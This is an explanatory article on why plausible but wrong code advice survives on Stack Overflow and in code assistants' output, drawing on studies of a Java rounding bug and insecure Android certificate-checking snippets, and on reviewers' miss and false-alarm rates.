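# How programmers detect plausible but wrong technical advice, and what this teaches about overseeing code assistants

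## What makes a technical answer plausible but wrong

Plausible but wrong technical advice is an answer or code change that looks right to a competent reader, and may run or pass tests, but is incorrect, outdated, insecure or unsuited to the task. Programmers have long had to deal with it in answers from strangers. From 2008, many of those answers came from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programming. In the 2020s, a growing share has come from code assistants, AI systems that answer programming questions or write code on request. Some assistants now work as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction.

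When Stack Overflow (2025) asked developers which frustrations they had run into with AI tools, 66% picked solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", more than picked any other option. The second most common frustration, at 45%, was that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. The two are probably related, since finding the fault in a nearly correct answer takes more work than rejecting a plainly bad one.

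### How a Stack Overflow page works, and how an assistant differs

A Stack Overflow page starts with one question. Other users post answers below it, and readers vote each answer up or down, giving it a score. The person who asked can also mark one answer as "accepted", which puts a green check mark beside it. Users leave short comments under an answer, often to point out a fault or a newer method, and users with some standing on the site can edit what others wrote. In *Stack Overflow Launches* (Joel on Software, 2008), co-founder Joel Spolsky presented voting as the main quality control. Readers vote down answers that are obviously wrong, and the best ones rise. There was deliberately no room for discussion, because sorting by votes scrambles any conversation, and editing was meant to replace discussion.

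The check mark on an accepted answer carries less information than newcomers tend to assume. It records one judgment, made at one time by the asker, who needed help with the question. At launch, the accepted answer appeared above all the others, whatever its score. Users had requested a change since 2013, and in 2021 the company announced on Meta Stack Exchange, the forum where users discuss how the site is run, that answers would from then on appear strictly in order of votes. A post on Code Golf Meta Stack Exchange, the equivalent forum of a sister site, sums up the old complaint that the asker may accept a wrong answer, or one that later goes out of date.

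Votes pool more opinions, but a voter does not have to run the code. A vote from ten years ago also counts as much as one from yesterday, so freeCodeCamp, which teaches programming, advises beginners to look carefully at the dates of both the question and the answer.

Even so, a Stack Overflow page shows disagreement. A reader who scrolls down may find a competing answer, or a comment saying that the code breaks on Windows. An assistant normally gives one answer, in an even tone, with no dissent beside it. The user can ask for alternatives or objections, and many assistants can search the web and cite what they find, but no other person has seen that reply, so nobody has voted on it or corrected it. On the other hand, the user can give the assistant their own code and software versions, so the reply is more likely to fit their case than an old page about somebody else's, and a coding agent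 can run the code before handing it over.

### Four kinds of error

An answer can go wrong in several ways, and the differences matter because they call for different checks.

- Incorrect: the code does not do what its author says it does. Example: a leap-year function that tests only whether the year divides by four gets 1900 and 2100 wrong.
- Outdated: the answer was right once, and the software has changed since. Example: dividing 7 by 2 with a single slash gave 3 in Python 2 and gives 3.5 in Python 3.
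- Insecure: the code does its job and also leaves an opening for an attacker. Example: a login page pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type a command of their own.
- Correct for a different question: the code works, but the asker needed something else. Example: the asker wants to remove duplicates from a list and keep its order, and the answer removes the duplicates but loses the order.

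These partly overlap. An encryption method may be secure when someone recommends it but insecure five years later because researchers have broken it. An answer can also be right for the person who asked and wrong for the next person who copies it.

Some errors show up immediately. If the code in an answer is missing a bracket, the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) stops and prints an error message. The programmer loses a few minutes and looks for another answer.

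None of the four examples above produces an error message. The leap-year function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a programmer who tries 2023, 2024 and 2025 sees three right results. The list example can also pass a test, because a short, tidy list may keep its order by luck. The login page's fault is even harder to notice, because it shows only when someone deliberately types hostile input. Errors like these are silent, meaning that the code runs and its ordinary behavior doesn't reveal them.

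This limits what a crowd of readers can correct. Spolsky was describing answers that are *obviously* wrong. The first person to try code that does not compile will complain, but readers may thank and upvote the author of code with a silent error because it seemed to work for them. We should therefore expect most errors that survive in popular answers to be silent.

### Surface cues, checks and the two ways to misjudge an answer

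A surface cue is a feature of an answer's presentation or source, such as its votes, length, tone or author, that a reader uses to judge the answer without testing it. A check is an action that could show the answer to be wrong, such as running the code, reading the official documentation or testing an edge case. An edge case is an unusual input near the limits of what the code should handle, like the year 1900 for the leap-year function.

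Whether something is a surface cue or part of a check depends on how the reader uses it. A link to the documentation is a surface cue if the reader is reassured just by seeing it, but it becomes part of a check once they open it and compare it with the answer. Surface cues have some value, and nobody has time to test everything. But a cue is useful only to the extent that it tends to accompany correct answers, and a confident tone can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

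A reader can misjudge an answer by accepting a wrong one, called a miss, or by rejecting a correct one, called a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the reader rejects. As an invented example, suppose three readers each judge the same 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| Reader | Misses (of 20 wrong) | Miss rate | False alarms (of 80 correct) | False-alarm rate |
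|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by surface cues | 12 | 60% | 8 | 10% |
| Goes by the same cues, but is more suspicious | 6 | 30% | 32 | 40% |
| Tests each answer on edge cases | 4 | 20% | 4 | 5% |

The suspicious reader halves the misses by demanding more votes or a more assured tone before accepting an answer, but knows no more about any of the answers than before. Because some wrong answers look better than some correct ones, the stricter standard rejects more of both. Here it catches 6 more wrong answers and discards 24 more good ones, or four good answers for each additional bad one. A reader who rejects everything never misses, but has a false-alarm rate of 100% and gets no use from the answers.

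The reader who tests does better on both counts because testing brings in new information. The leap-year function gives the wrong result for 1900 however well the surrounding text reads, and a correct function passes even if its author explained it badly. Not every check is this useful, though. A test with a mistake in it can reject correct code, and trying more years would not expose the hole in the login page, which takes a check aimed at security. Checks also take time, so people fall back on cues.

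As a source improves, suspicious readers also reject more good answers for each extra bad one they catch. If only 2 of the 100 answers were wrong and the two cue-reading readers kept the same rates, switching from ordinary to suspicious reading would mean rejecting about 49 more good answers for each extra bad one caught. A count of caught errors therefore means little by itself. If a warning or a training course leads people to catch more errors, they may have become better at telling right from wrong, or they may simply be rejecting more answers of every kind. To tell which, we need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good answers they reject.

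Calibrated trust, which means relying on a source more in the areas where it is right more often, is better than general suspicion. A programmer might accept an assistant's routine code in a popular language after a quick run, but read every line when the subject is encryption or an obscure library. But calibration depends on feedback. Someone who copied the leap-year function years ago still counts it as a success, so silent errors make a source's record look better than it is, especially in the areas where the reader checks least.

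### Pull requests, code review and test suites

Programming teams supplement individual judgment with code review and, often, automated tests. A programmer normally submits a proposed change as a pull request, which shows the lines to be added and removed, usually with a short description of the change's purpose. In code review, another programmer reads the change, asks questions, and then approves it or sends it back before it joins the main codebase. Many projects also have a test suite, a set of programs that run the code and check whether it behaves as expected.

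In code review, approving a faulty change is a miss and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. A tidy description and a trusted author's name are surface cues, while running the test suite is a check. But a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of. If the tests for the leap-year function include only 2023 and 2024, the function passes, and the reviewer sees a reassuring green mark next to a wrong change. Coding agents now submit pull requests too, so reviewers must decide how far to rely on an assistant even if they never use one themselves.

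### Where developers stood in 2026

Stack Overflow's annual developer survey for 2026 gives a fair picture of how developers regard AI tools. It received 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). Respondents chose to take part, and the company recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that frequent users of the site are therefore more likely to see the survey, so the results may not represent developers worldwide.

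The survey asked people whether they currently use AI tools or agents in their job and had them mark each type of tool that applied, according to Our World in Data. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% use at least one. Antipov's *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* (2026) gives the same figure and adds that 66% use coding assistants or agents. Earlier surveys asked about AI tools in the "development process", and the share under that wording rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). Because the question changed, the increase from 79% to 83% is weak evidence of growth.

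Trust is much more conditional than use. Asked how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow, 14,304 people chose among six statements:

| Answer to the 2026 trust question | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
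| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

So 6.6% trust the output for important work decisions without attaching a condition. The share who let AI inform such decisions is probably higher, because someone who does so after checking could have chosen the first statement instead. That statement comes close to describing calibrated trust, but respondents decide for themselves what counts as easy to verify, and silent errors are the kind that seem verified when they are not. Respondents also reported their attitudes, not how often they miss errors, and researchers have had to study chatbots' errors and code reviewers' habits separately.

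Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 figures for trust in AI are not comparable because the surveys asked different questions. In 2025, Stack Overflow asked how much developers trusted the *accuracy* of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", and reported 33% trusting and 46% distrusting. In 2026, it added up the four trusting statements and reported that more than 87% had some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". A developer who somewhat distrusted AI output in 2025 could choose one of those statements, "when I can easily verify the output", without having changed their mind.

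How developers use AI fits this caution. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know, where they are best placed to spot a mistake, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which serve real users.

Developers also want to see where an answer came from. Of the 13,945 who responded on source attribution, 52.1% called it very important and 26.5% called it important, about 79% in total. Stack Overflow's headline figure of 93% also includes the 14.0% who called it only somewhat important. Few developers seem to rely on AI alone. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a smaller early-2026 survey on learning, 1% used only AI, while 58% used it with technical documentation. But developers who want a source don't necessarily open it. In the main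 2026 survey, 64% said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, and 16% said they visit more often to check the source of an AI answer.

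## A rounding error in a widely copied Java snippet

In 2010, a Stack Overflow user asked how to turn a number of bytes into readable text in Java, such as "123.5 MB" for 123,456,789 bytes. Andreas Lundblad posted a short function that did this. By 2018 his answer had over a thousand upvotes and hundreds of thousands of views, and programmers had copied the function into hundreds of files in public projects. The function contained a rounding error, which Lundblad explained in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (2019).

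### How the function goes wrong

The asker did not specify the format, but the example implied a number from 1 to 999.9 followed by a unit. An earlier answer tried each unit in turn in a loop. Lundblad wanted to avoid the loop, so he calculated the unit with a logarithm. Each unit is 1,000 times the one before, so the base-1000 logarithm of the byte count, rounded down, gives the unit. For 5,000,000 bytes, the logarithm is about 2.23, which rounds down to 2, meaning megabytes. The function then divides by 1,000 twice and prints "5.0 MB".

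For 999,999 bytes, the same steps go wrong:

1. The logarithm to base 1000 is about 1.99999986.
2. The function drops the fraction, which leaves 1, so it chooses kilobytes.
3. It divides 999,999 by 1,000 and gets 999.999.
4. It rounds this to one decimal place and prints "1000.0 kB".

The correct output is "1.0 MB". The function chooses the unit before it rounds, and the rounding then pushes the number out of that unit's range.

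| Bytes | Function prints | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 999 B | 999 B |
| 1,000 | 1.0 kB | 1.0 kB |
| 999,949 | 999.9 kB | 999.9 kB |
| 999,950 | 1000.0 kB | 1.0 MB |
| 999,999 | 1000.0 kB | 1.0 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 MB | 1.0 MB |

The same thing happens just below a gigabyte, a terabyte and so on. The function's second mode, which uses units of 1,024, likewise prints "1024.0 KiB" for sizes just below 1 MiB.

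Lundblad first changed the function to switch to the next unit at 999,950 bytes, 999,950,000 bytes, and so on. That worked until sizes approached an exabyte, which is a billion gigabytes. For 999,949,999,999,999,999 bytes, the repaired function printed "1000.0 PB" instead of "999.9 PB". The error came from floating-point arithmetic, which computers usually use to handle fractions. Java's standard floating-point type keeps only about 16 significant digits, and at this size the values it can store are 128 apart. The function therefore treated the count as 999,950,000,000,000,000, which rounds up to 1000.0 PB.

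To get around this, Lundblad divided very large counts by 1,000 before the floating-point step. He also found that one of the twelve thresholds for changing unit came out slightly wrong, and added a correction for it. The finished function handles all these cases, but it is so hard to read that he would not use it in production.

A companion page, Programming.Guide's *Java*, recommends a simpler version that returns to a loop. While the count is 999,950 or more, the loop divides it by 1,000, discards the remainder and moves up one unit. For 999,999 bytes, one division leaves 999 and changes the unit from kilobytes to megabytes. The last step divides 999 by 1,000 and prints 0.999 as "1.0 MB". Because the loop works in whole numbers, it also handles the case near an exabyte correctly.

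### Why votes and readers did not expose it

The error affects 50 of the 999,000 sizes that the function shows in kilobytes, or about one in 20,000. The share is the same for each larger unit up to petabytes. Someone who tries the function on a few files will almost certainly see only correct results. Even a test with 1,000 random sizes between 1 kB and 1 MB would miss the error about 95% of the time. Votes from people who had tried the function on ordinary files therefore did little to show that it was free of this error.

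The error is also mild. A user who sees "1000.0 kB" still knows how big the file is and has little reason to complain. By contrast, an early version of the answer confused units of 1,000 with units of 1,024. That mistake affected ordinary file sizes too, and it did not last long.

Comparing answers would not have helped readers find the error. When Lundblad checked in 2019, all 22 answers to the question had it or a variant of it, including answers that relied on well-known libraries. A careful reader who compared several of them might well have taken their agreement as confirmation.

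Running the function on 999,999 would have exposed the error. This is a boundary input, one right beside a point where the output should change. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) describes testing at such points as a way to make tests more effective, but says programmers have been slow to adopt it.

Tests that cover only some of the boundaries between units can miss this error. YourBasic's *Format byte size as kilobytes, megabytes, gigabytes* offers a similar function in Go, with a table of sample results. The samples include 999, 1,000, 1,023 and 1,024 bytes, which lie on both sides of the first change of unit, and the function gets them all right. None is just below a megabyte, where this function also prints "1000.0 kB".

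Software can help find the boundaries. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) uses Lundblad's function to illustrate a search for pairs of inputs that are close together but give very different outputs. The search scores each pair by dividing the difference between the outputs by the difference between the inputs. A simple measure of the difference between outputs is the difference in their lengths. Going from 99,949 to 99,950 bytes changes "99.9 kB" to "100.0 kB", which is one character longer, so the pair scores 1. Going from 999,999 to 1,000,000 changes "1000.0 kB" to "1.0 MB", which is three characters shorter, so that pair scores 3. But a high score only marks a sudden change, which correct code can also produce, so someone still has to recognize that "1000.0 kB" is wrong.

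### Why the copies kept the error

Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, measured how often programmers credit the source of code they copy. They picked the ten Stack Overflow answers that Java files on GitHub, a code-sharing site, linked to most often. For each answer, they wrote a search pattern that allowed for small changes to the code, then ran it over all the public Java files in a large GitHub data set. They inspected up to 50 matches per pattern and found no false ones.

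Lundblad's function appeared in 997 files, 448 of them distinct. Of the distinct files, 97 (21.7%) linked to the answer or its question. A more generous count, which includes links in files that the pattern missed, gives 27.2%. The function had the most links of the ten, but three others had more distinct copies, so "most copied" in Lundblad's title is an overstatement.

Baltes and Diehl also ran two broader searches and concluded that programmers credit at most a quarter of the Java code they copy from Stack Overflow. In the largest search, which looked for exact copies of thousands of snippets, 7.6% of 1,369 matches had a link. When they asked 122 developers about the last time they had copied a snippet, 40% said they had added a link in the code. Baltes and Diehl suspect that some respondents gave the answer that sounded better.

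A missing link matters when someone later corrects the original. A project that uses a published library can get the correction by installing the next release, but a pasted function is part of the project's own code, and nothing updates it. According to *SOTorrent* (2018), Stack Overflow has no version control or bug tracking for snippets. By November 2023, Lundblad's Stack Overflow answer, with a score of 1,486, opened with a notice that the original was flawed, followed by the new code. Someone maintaining one of the 351 distinct files without a link has nothing to lead them to that notice. A link would give them a place to look when something seems wrong, though it would not repair the function.

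OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, contained a copy of the function. After Baltes and Diehl pointed this out, the OpenJDK team replaced the code because of legal concerns about copying from Stack Overflow, not because of the rounding error.

### How common faulty snippets are

Lundblad's function is one unusually popular snippet with a mild error. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) searched far more code for a more serious problem, calls to library functions that omit the steps needed to use them safely. They collected common ways of using 100 Java library functions from GitHub projects, confirmed 180 of these patterns by hand, and used a program to compare 217,818 Stack Overflow posts with them. They found that 31% of the posts departed from a pattern in a way that might crash a program or waste its resources.

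That figure probably overstates the problem, because code can depart from common practice without being wrong. The researchers inspected 400 of the flagged posts and judged that 289 (72%) could harm a program that reused the code unchanged. If those 400 are typical of the flagged posts, about 22% of all the posts had a real fault of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues found that posts with upvotes or an acceptance mark were not necessarily more reliable. *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, an earlier draft of the study, covered a smaller set of 31,801 posts and reported that the program flagged 51% of the accepted or upvoted posts and 50% of the rest.

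An example in the draft suggests why. An accepted and upvoted answer shows how to write data to a file but never closes the file. This usually does no harm in a short program, because the operating system closes the file when the program ends. A program that runs for weeks and opens many files can reach the limit on open files and fail, but a voter who tried the code briefly would not see that.

Some of the same researchers turned the method into a browser extension, which Reinhardt, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined*. It warns people reading a Stack Overflow post when the code departs from common usage, and shows how to repair it. Votes don't give readers this information. But if the extension is about as accurate as the 2018 study, nearly three in ten of its warnings will be about harmless code.

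Programmers also copy code from software projects to Stack Overflow, where it can go out of date. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues, 2018) compared 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers with the code of 111 open-source projects. Software identified 2,289 similar pairs, which two researchers checked by hand. They found strong evidence that 153 snippets came from the projects. The projects had since changed or deleted their own versions of 100 of these, and in 10 cases the change fixed a bug. Most of the other changes were improvements or tidying, and the researchers judged that outdated snippets did little damage.

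When the researchers returned to the 100 outdated answers in May 2018, 99 were still marked as accepted, and only 6 had a comment warning of a problem. Every snippet in the study came from an accepted answer, so the results cannot show whether accepted answers are more reliable than others.

The lack of warnings may be because many people who find problems don't report them. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues also surveyed 87 people who reused code from the site. Of the 57 who had run into problems with the code, 36 said they never reported them. This was a small convenience sample, but it suggests that a lack of complaints on a page is weak evidence that its code works.

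One of the buggy snippets was another function for displaying byte counts, from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. It had a race condition, a fault in which two parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Hadoop's developers rewrote the function in February 2013, but a Stack Overflow answer from 2009 still showed the old version in October 2017. The researchers also found the old version in two popular projects, deeplearning4j and Apache Hive, though they could not tell whether it had come from Stack Overflow. After the researchers reported it, the deeplearning4j developers wrote their own fix, and the Hive developers deleted the function because nothing used it. Testing boundary inputs does little to catch a fault like this, because the fault depends on the timing of the calls.

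## Insecure Android code copied from Stack Overflow

Lundblad's rounding error did little harm, and anyone who tried 999,999 could see it. Some copied code is far more dangerous and has faults that ordinary use never reveals. A common example is a few lines of Java that make an Android app accept any security certificate.

### How the error message disappears

When an app connects to its server over HTTPS, it encrypts the traffic with a protocol called TLS (formerly SSL). Encryption does little good if the app is connected to the wrong computer, so the server first sends a certificate, a file that ties the server's name to its encryption key. The app should check that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate, and that the certificate names the server the app is trying to reach.

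During development, these checks often fail for innocent reasons. For instance, a company's test server may use a certificate the company signed itself, so Android refuses the connection and reports an error. A programmer who searches for that error can find code that replaces the app's trust manager, the component that checks certificates. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) found one such replacement in more apps than any other insecure snippet. The code, which they print in full, has empty methods for checking server and client certificates.

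In Java, a trust manager rejects a certificate by throwing an exception, which stops the connection. If its checking method finishes without throwing one, the connection goes ahead, so an empty method approves every certificate. The error message disappears because the app no longer performs the check that produced it.

An attacker can then read the traffic as follows:

1. The attacker runs a Wi-Fi network and redirects the app's connection to their own computer.
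2. That computer presents a certificate the attacker made.
3. The app accepts it and sends the user's password over an encrypted connection to the attacker.
4. The attacker reads the password and passes the traffic on to the real server.

This is a man-in-the-middle attack. The user sees a normal login, and a test suite that logs in and fetches data also passes, because the app works with the real server. A test exposes the flaw only if it connects the app to a server whose certificate the app should reject. The safe fix is to make the app trust one specific test certificate and still reject other unknown ones, but this takes more code.

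### How much of this code reached Android apps

Fischer and colleagues started with a copy of every Stack Overflow post up to March 2016. They searched the questions tagged "android" and their answers for snippets that called a security library, and found 3,834 distinct ones, nearly two-thirds of them in questions.

Two reviewers hand-labeled the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers, and a third helped settle disagreements. They called a snippet insecure only if it was clearly vulnerable, for example because it accepted every certificate or contained a fixed encryption key. If a snippet's security depended on a value the programmer would supply later, they labeled it secure. By this standard, 420 of the snippets (31%) were insecure.

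The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorted snippets into secure and insecure. It relied on the words and symbols in each snippet and did not analyze what the code did. It labeled 1,161 of all 3,834 snippets (30%) insecure.

They then searched for the snippets in 1,305,820 free Android apps from Google Play. The store distributes apps in compiled form, which can't be searched for the snippets' text, so the researchers converted apps and snippets into a common format and compared how data passed from one instruction to the next. A match also required the same calls to security libraries and the same fixed values, since one value can decide whether encryption is secure.

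| Apps containing | Number | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| A security-related snippet | 200,672 | 15.4% |
| At least one insecure snippet | 196,403 | 15.0% |
| The empty trust manager | 180,388 | 13.8% |
| Any other insecure snippet | 43,941 | 3.4% |

Of the apps with a security-related snippet, 97.9% had at least one insecure one. The figure is so high because of a single snippet, the empty trust manager, which was in 92% of the apps that had any insecure snippet. On Stack Overflow itself, the classifier labeled only 30% of the security code insecure.

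Another insecure snippet, found in 18,000 apps, encrypted data using AES in ECB mode. AES is a strong standard method, but ECB turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the data remain visible. Programmers can end up using ECB by accident, because Java defaults to it when the code specifies "AES" without a mode. The encrypted text looks like gibberish and decrypts correctly, so a quick test won't reveal the problem.

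### Whether the code was copied, and whether attackers could use it

In the best of five test rounds, the classifier missed 19 of 84 insecure snippets (23%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones (4%). These errors affect the headline figure less than the rates suggest, because that figure comes mostly from the empty trust manager, which accepts every certificate and is undoubtedly insecure.

It is less certain that the code came from Stack Overflow. An empty method has no instructions to compare, so for trust managers the researchers looked for empty methods with the right names. An app would also match if its programmer had left those methods empty without visiting the site. Also, 198,347 apps matched a snippet from a question, and only 40,786 matched one from an answer. People who ask questions often post code they already have, so some of this code was probably in circulation before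 it appeared on the site.

Fischer and colleagues concede that their method does not prove where the code came from. They consider Stack Overflow the likely source because developers rely on it heavily and snippets with more views turned up in more apps. That is reasonable evidence that copying happened, but it doesn't show how many of the 196,403 apps got their insecure code that way.

The researchers also did not attack the apps. An empty trust manager is a serious risk if the app sends passwords or payments through it, but a much smaller one if the app only downloads public pictures. The danger of other flaws also depends on how the app uses the code. For example, one AES mode is vulnerable to a known attack only when an app and a server exchange messages, so the researchers labeled it insecure only in that case.

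Some of the apps with an insecure snippet handled sensitive data, including 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps. Fischer and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found 8% of 13,500 popular free Android apps vulnerable to man-in-the-middle attacks.

### Working code and secure code

Matching code in finished apps cannot show whether Stack Overflow makes programmers write less secure code. Perhaps less careful programmers use it more. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking For*, addressed this with a lab experiment. They asked 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, to write code that involved security and privacy, under time limits. They assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

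- any source they liked
- Stack Overflow only
- the official Android documentation only
- books only

Participants who could use only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those who used the official documentation or books, but the documentation group produced significantly less working code than the Stack Overflow group. Each condition had an average of only 13 or 14 people, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of the size of these differences. It is still better evidence of cause than the app study because the researchers decided who used which source.

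The trade-off helps explain why developers keep using a source that leads them to write insecure code. A programmer with a deadline notices immediately when code doesn't work. If it works but is insecure, nothing happens until somebody attacks it, which may be years later or never.

The researchers also examined the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened. Only 25% helped with the assigned tasks, and only 17% contained secure snippets. The other 83% were not necessarily insecure, since a thread may contain no relevant code. Participants who opened a thread with secure code would still have had to recognize it.

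The tasks were ordinary. In a random sample of 200,000 apps from Google Play, 93.6% used at least one of the library calls that participants had used. Many of the participants' security errors also appeared in those apps.

### Votes, acceptance marks and reputation

Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied Java answers in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, and their results bear on whether a programmer who can't judge a trust manager can rely on other readers to have done so. They looked for security code that appeared on Stack Overflow more than once in similar form and labeled it by hand, using rules from the 2017 study. They found 785 answers with secure code and 644 (45%) with insecure code. Among answers about TLS, 355 of 505 (70%) were insecure. Code that broke none of the rules counted as secure, so some of the "secure" answers may have other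 faults. Because the sample contains only duplicated code, the 45% figure may not hold for all security answers on the site.

Insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for secure ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.97), so it does not show that voters prefer insecure code. The test compares how the two groups rank, and a few very popular insecure answers can raise the average without affecting the ranking much. In the 2017 study, the averages were almost equal, at 4.4 for insecure answers and 4.8 for secure ones. Together, the two results suggest that readers can learn almost nothing about an answer's security from its score.

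The 2019 study found that many users voted for the trust-everything code mainly because it was simple and got rid of connection errors, which they could see for themselves. Insecure answers also tended to be slightly older, which gave them more time to collect votes. Some used methods that were acceptable at the time but that researchers later broke.

The study's counts also show what would happen if a reader used one cue as a strict rule. "Trusted users" have at least 20,000 reputation points, which Stack Overflow awards mainly when other people vote for a user's posts.

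| Rule | Misses (of 644 insecure) | Miss rate | False alarms (of 785 secure) | False-alarm rate | Insecure share of answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use any answer | 644 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 45% |
| Use accepted answers only | 239 | 37% | 488 | 62% | 45% |
| Use answers by trusted users only | 71 | 11% | 648 | 83% | 34% |

Choosing accepted answers avoids insecure code about as well as choosing at random, since 37% of the insecure answers and 38% of the secure ones were accepted. Reputation is a slightly better guide. Of trusted users' answers, 34% were insecure, compared with 47% of everyone else's. But a reader who used only trusted users' answers would reject five out of six secure answers.

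One likely reason is that people can earn reputation in subjects other than security. The researchers describe an Android expert with 17,700 points who had posted nine insecure snippets, two of which trusted all certificates. They found no sign that the expert meant to mislead anyone.

Code that appeared in many answers was not necessarily safe either. The largest group of similar insecure snippets had 32 copies of the trust-everything code, 13 of them in accepted answers. For 25 of the 32, neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger. A reader who compared these answers could be reassured by their agreement, as with the 22 answers that shared the byte-count error.

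### Why trained reviewers also disagree

For *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) took popular C++ answers that projects on GitHub linked to, removed exact duplicates, and reviewed 2,056 snippets from 1,325 answers by hand. They found 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers, about 5% of the answers. This is far below the 45% for Java, but the Java study looked only at code for security tasks, while Verdi and colleagues looked at C++ code of every kind.

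One of the vulnerable answers shows how to generate a random string of letters and digits. It was the accepted answer, with a score of 263 and more than 174,000 views. The code picks each character from a list of 62 but counts 63, so about once in 63 picks it selects the invisible null character that marks the end of a string in C++. A ten-character string has about a 15% chance of containing one, and other code may then treat the string as ending there. Someone who prints two or three strings will probably see nothing wrong.

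The code also never gives the random number generator a starting value, so a program that uses it unchanged can produce the same "random" strings every time it starts. That could be disastrous for passwords but hardly matters for naming temporary files.

Three reviewers trained in C++ security did the main review. Before discussion, their agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team settled the cases by group discussion and majority vote, and the whole process took 868 hours. If trained reviewers differ this much after reading the code closely, casual readers' votes are unlikely to do better. The low agreement also makes the count of 99 uncertain. The most frequent label was "bad coding practices", which covers weaknesses that may not be exploitable on their own.

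### Warnings where programmers copy code

Unlike a vote, a comment can describe a specific fault. But in the 2017 study, insecure snippets with a security warning in the comments appeared in more apps than those without one. Commenters had also warned about the empty trust manager. Insecure answers with warnings had a higher average score (15.5) than those without (6.2).

Popular answers attract more comments and more copying, so warnings and copying can rise together even if warnings don't encourage copying. Still, many programmers evidently used the code despite the warnings. Some may never have read the comments. Others may have meant to remove the code later. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that developers turned off TLS protection for testing and then forgot to turn it back on.

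Fischer and colleagues therefore proposed a browser extension that would classify a snippet while the programmer was looking at it or copying it. In a follow-up, they flagged Java snippets that misused encryption and suggested more secure ones, as Jallow and Bugiel (2025) describe in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*. The suggestion matters as much as the flag, because a programmer who sees only a warning still has to fix the original error before a deadline. A secure snippet for the same job lets them do that without giving up security.

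Such a tool depends on the accuracy of its classifier. If 300 of 1,000 snippets were insecure and the tool made errors at the rates from the 2017 test, it would flag about 258 snippets, and about 90% of those warnings would be correct. It would miss about 68 insecure snippets, or one in eleven of the snippets without a warning. A programmer who took the absence of a warning as approval could easily become less careful with the unflagged snippets.

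Verdi and colleagues built a browser extension that avoids some of this uncertainty. It looks up each answer in a database of snippets that people have reviewed, explains any known vulnerability, and recommends alternatives from other posts. However, it can warn only about snippets that someone has already reviewed. Verdi and colleagues did not measure whether programmers who used the extension copied insecure code less often.

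The researchers sent 174 reports to GitHub projects that had already copied vulnerable snippets. Each report included an example attack and a way to fix the code. Of the 15 who replied, none disputed the vulnerability, but only two said they had fixed it. Eight chose to keep the code, saying that nobody could reach it from the internet. That may be true in some cases, but it could change if someone reuses the code elsewhere. Fourteen of the 15 agreed that automatic detection would be useful, though this may overstate the demand, since people who answer a security report probably care more about security than those who ignore it.

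### Fixes that come after copying

Even an accurate warning cannot help someone who copied the code before anyone noticed the fault. Jallow and Bugiel (2024) studied this problem in open-source projects in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security*. They give the example of a C/C++ snippet that appeared in January 2013 with three weaknesses. A revision had removed two of them by July 2020, but anyone who copied the first version still has all three unless they went back to look.

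Projects seldom seem to repair such code on their own. Verdi and colleagues checked 287 GitHub files and found that 253 (88%) still had the vulnerability.

The original post often stays unchanged, too. In a 2025 paper, Jallow and Bugiel used software to identify comments and edits about security. About 3.1 million posts had at least one such comment, but only 98,139 of them (3%) also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share with a security fix is probably higher, because most people who edit code on the site leave the description blank.

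### Whether older findings still hold

A study of Stack Overflow describes the site at one date, since posts change and new ones arrive. Jallow and Bugiel reviewed 42 studies of faulty or insecure code on the site and repeated six of them, as far as they could, with newer data. Four of the six gave significantly different results.

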